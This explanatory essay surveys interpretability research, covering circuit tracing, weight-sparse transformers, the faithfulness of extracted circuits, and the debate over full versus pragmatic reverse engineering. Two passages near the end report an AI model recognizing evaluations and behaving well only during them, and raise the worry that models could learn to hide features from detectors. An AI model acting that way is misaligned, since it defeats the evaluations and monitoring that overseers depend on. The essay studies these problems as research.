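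Anthropic's *circuit tracing*, introduced in 2025, works on much larger models and many kinds of behavior. It uses a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to approximate what a model's layers compute, using a dictionary of features. Researchers replace those layers with the transcoder and draw a graph of how much the active features influenced one another and the answer.

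Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that this method doesn't fully explain why an attention head attends to one word rather than another. They also note that the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to draw a separate graph for each prompt. Each graph therefore explains only one answer, whereas the rules of the sprinkler model apply to every input.

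The substitute may also work differently from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms give identical results. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The type of transcoder used in circuit tracing can rewrite a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations. Suppose a network first computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C. A transcoder could still give the right answer by responding to A, B and C all at once. The graph would then have no variable for "A and B", so it couldn't show the effect of changing that variable.

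Even a correct explanation of one model may not apply to another. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without knowing what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If the two models share an algorithm, each should resemble the other as closely as it resembles its own variants. In the task with John and Mary, models scored an average of 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, where 1 means indistinguishable, but only 0.13 between the families. An explanation of a Pythia model with 160 million weights may therefore hold for one with 2.8 billion, but probably not for GPT-2.

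### Understanding through restrictions

Some people who replied to Wentworth and Byrnes thought that symbolic systems are easier to understand because their parts can interact only in restricted ways, however those parts are labeled. The respondent who partly persuaded Wentworth added that a neural network, unlike an inference algorithm on a Bayes net, may compute almost anything, so there is more to inspect and more room for dangerous computations.

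A reply to Byrnes made a similar argument from computer security. People who want a secure program restrict how they write it from the start, because proving an arbitrary program safe afterward is much harder. For example, a program is certain to stop if every loop in it repeats a fixed number of times, but it can be practically impossible to tell whether a program from the internet will ever stop. The reply's example was the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. At the time, nobody had proved that this always leads to 1. Other readers objected that mathematicians had proved a good deal about the procedure, and that computers had confirmed the result for every number up to 2⁷¹. That is true, but it took a huge effort for a program of a few lines, which supports the reply's point that arbitrary programs are hard to analyze.

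In the sprinkler model, no arrow runs from the sprinkler to the rain, so the sprinkler can't directly influence the rain. We can use this restriction without reading any labels or probabilities. In an ordinary network layer, any neuron can influence every neuron in the next layer, so the pattern of connections rules out very little.

If this argument is right, a neural network with far fewer connections should be easier to understand, even if it still learns all its variables from data and nobody labels them.

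### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such networks on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept a smaller share of the weights as training went on, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. In a layer that links 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, this would leave 1,000 of a million possible connections, an average of one per neuron. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so this limit makes the network less likely to do it.

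They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze the rest of the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in *dense* models (ordinary models, which use nearly all their weights) that predicted code equally well.

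One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether a piece of text is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The second neuron arose in training without anyone designing it, and it is very close to a symbolic variable with two values.

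A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The network averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, whereas a programmer would count the brackets. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 symbols but only 0.01 over 200. As with the tree detector that looks for green pixels, people who understood the mechanism could predict where it would fail. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

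Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, sparser models predicted code less well, although larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. The circuits become harder to follow as tasks become more complicated. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task beforehand.

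A sparse model could instead be used to interpret an existing dense one. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's variable for quotation mark type and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark instead of a double one.

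### Whether the small circuits are real

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, and the difference was less clear on a third. But the search for a small circuit could also find things that weren't in the model.

Drori searched for a circuit that continues a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this nonsensical task with more than 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes. Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model. For example, one was positive for male names in the model but negative for female names in the circuit.

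In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every example used to find the circuits had one male and one female name, so the rule "use the opposite gender to the second name" worked as well as "use the gender of the first". Many circuits followed the opposite-gender rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in those cases, so it must have used the gender of the first name.

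These are false matches, which also affect searches for variables. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori adds that setting deactivated parts to zero, rather than to their averages as Gao and colleagues did, may have made the circuits less faithful. One possible remedy is to prove that a circuit agrees with the network instead of testing it on examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses methods for verifying neural networks to prove this agreement for every input within a continuous region.

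Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, give more evidence for sparse training without extracting circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

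| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia) | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the fairest because they have the same architecture and training data. Restricting the connections made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. This supports the argument from restrictions, since neither model has labels. But much remains unexplained, because at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Some may have failed only because the rules could refer to nearby words but not to meanings. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what it contributes.

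### Full reverse engineering or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Sparse autoencoders still leave substantial errors, and the team's expectation that classifiers built on their features would cope better with unfamiliar data proved mostly wrong. When researchers remove part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The team also saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

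The team now picks a concrete problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges them by whether they solve it. Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0% because the model recognized the tests and behaved well in them. When researchers found a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which didn't require knowing how the rest of the model worked.

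Leo Gao replied that the ambitious goal is still worth pursuing. He compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's full state and can reveal several of the programmer's false assumptions at once. He also expects that knowing why a safety method works will be more useful for future models than knowing that it has worked so far. He thinks the field has plenty of ways to measure progress, because every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests available. He hopes for a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1, which could then help researchers build a readable GPT-2.

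A skeptical reader answered that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Researchers could try to answer only specific questions about a model, the reader argued, but to be certain of an answer they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. If good but uncertain answers are enough, the reader saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another reader worried that developers who use simple detectors to correct a model may train it to hide what the detectors look for, and thought a fuller understanding might be harder to evade.

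The 2026 results partly support both sides. Rules for single weights work on new text and are an advance toward Gao's goal. But ARC's failure with 432 weights suggests that even a readable GPT-1 is a long way off, and Drori's circuits show that small, tidy explanations can be wrong.

The two programs also make different assumptions about representations. Full reverse engineering works only if the network can be described in simple parts, and the description is short enough to use. Gao and colleagues take seriously the idea that a dense network imitates a much larger, sparser one, which would support the view that the difference is one of complexity. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complicated tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

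The pragmatic approach relies on much weaker assumptions. Anthropic's researchers needed only one direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affected whether the model acted as if it were being tested. Such a direction can exist whether or not the rest of the network divides into symbolic variables. But the change in behavior doesn't prove that the direction represents only the recognition of a test, and the Google DeepMind team itself warns that researchers have to rule out side effects of the intervention.
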